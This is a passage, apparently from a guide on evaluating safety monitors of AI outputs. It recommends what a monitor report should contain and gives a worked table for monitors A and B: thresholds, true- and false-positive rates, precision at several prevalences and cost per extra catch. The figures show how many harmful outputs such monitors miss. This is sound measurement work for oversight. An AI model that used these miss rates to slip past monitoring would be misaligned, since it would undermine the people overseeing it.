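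*What Standard Evaluations Hide* recommends reporting every PPV with the assumed prevalence, the mix of benign items and a separate FPR for each kind of benign item. Gao adds the unit that an alarm acts on, the detector used for comparison and the cost. A full report of the gain for monitors A and B would contain the following.

| Figure | Value for monitors A and B |
|---|---|
| Unit, volume and prevalence | One million outputs, 100 harmful (assumed) |
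| Baseline | Monitor A, run once |
| Correlation within each class | 0.5 among benign outputs, 0.5 among harmful ones |
| Threshold | Set on separate benign outputs, for an FPR of 0.1% |
| FPR on new traffic | 0.1% overall, plus the rate for each common kind of benign output |
| TPR at that FPR | 14% for A, 22% for the combination |
| Gain in TPR | 8 points (95% interval 1 to 15, from 100 harmful test outputs) |
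| Harmful outputs caught and missed | 14 and 86 for A, 22 and 78 for the combination |
| False alarms | 1,000 for each |
| PPV | 1.4% for A, 2.1% for the combination |
| PPV if 10 outputs were harmful | 0.14% for A, 0.22% for the combination |
| PPV if 1,000 outputs were harmful | 12% for A, 18% for the combination |
| Source of the estimated misses | Labelled test set, checked against planted cases and a sample of unflagged outputs |
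| Cost per extra catch | $126, compared with $350 for more review |
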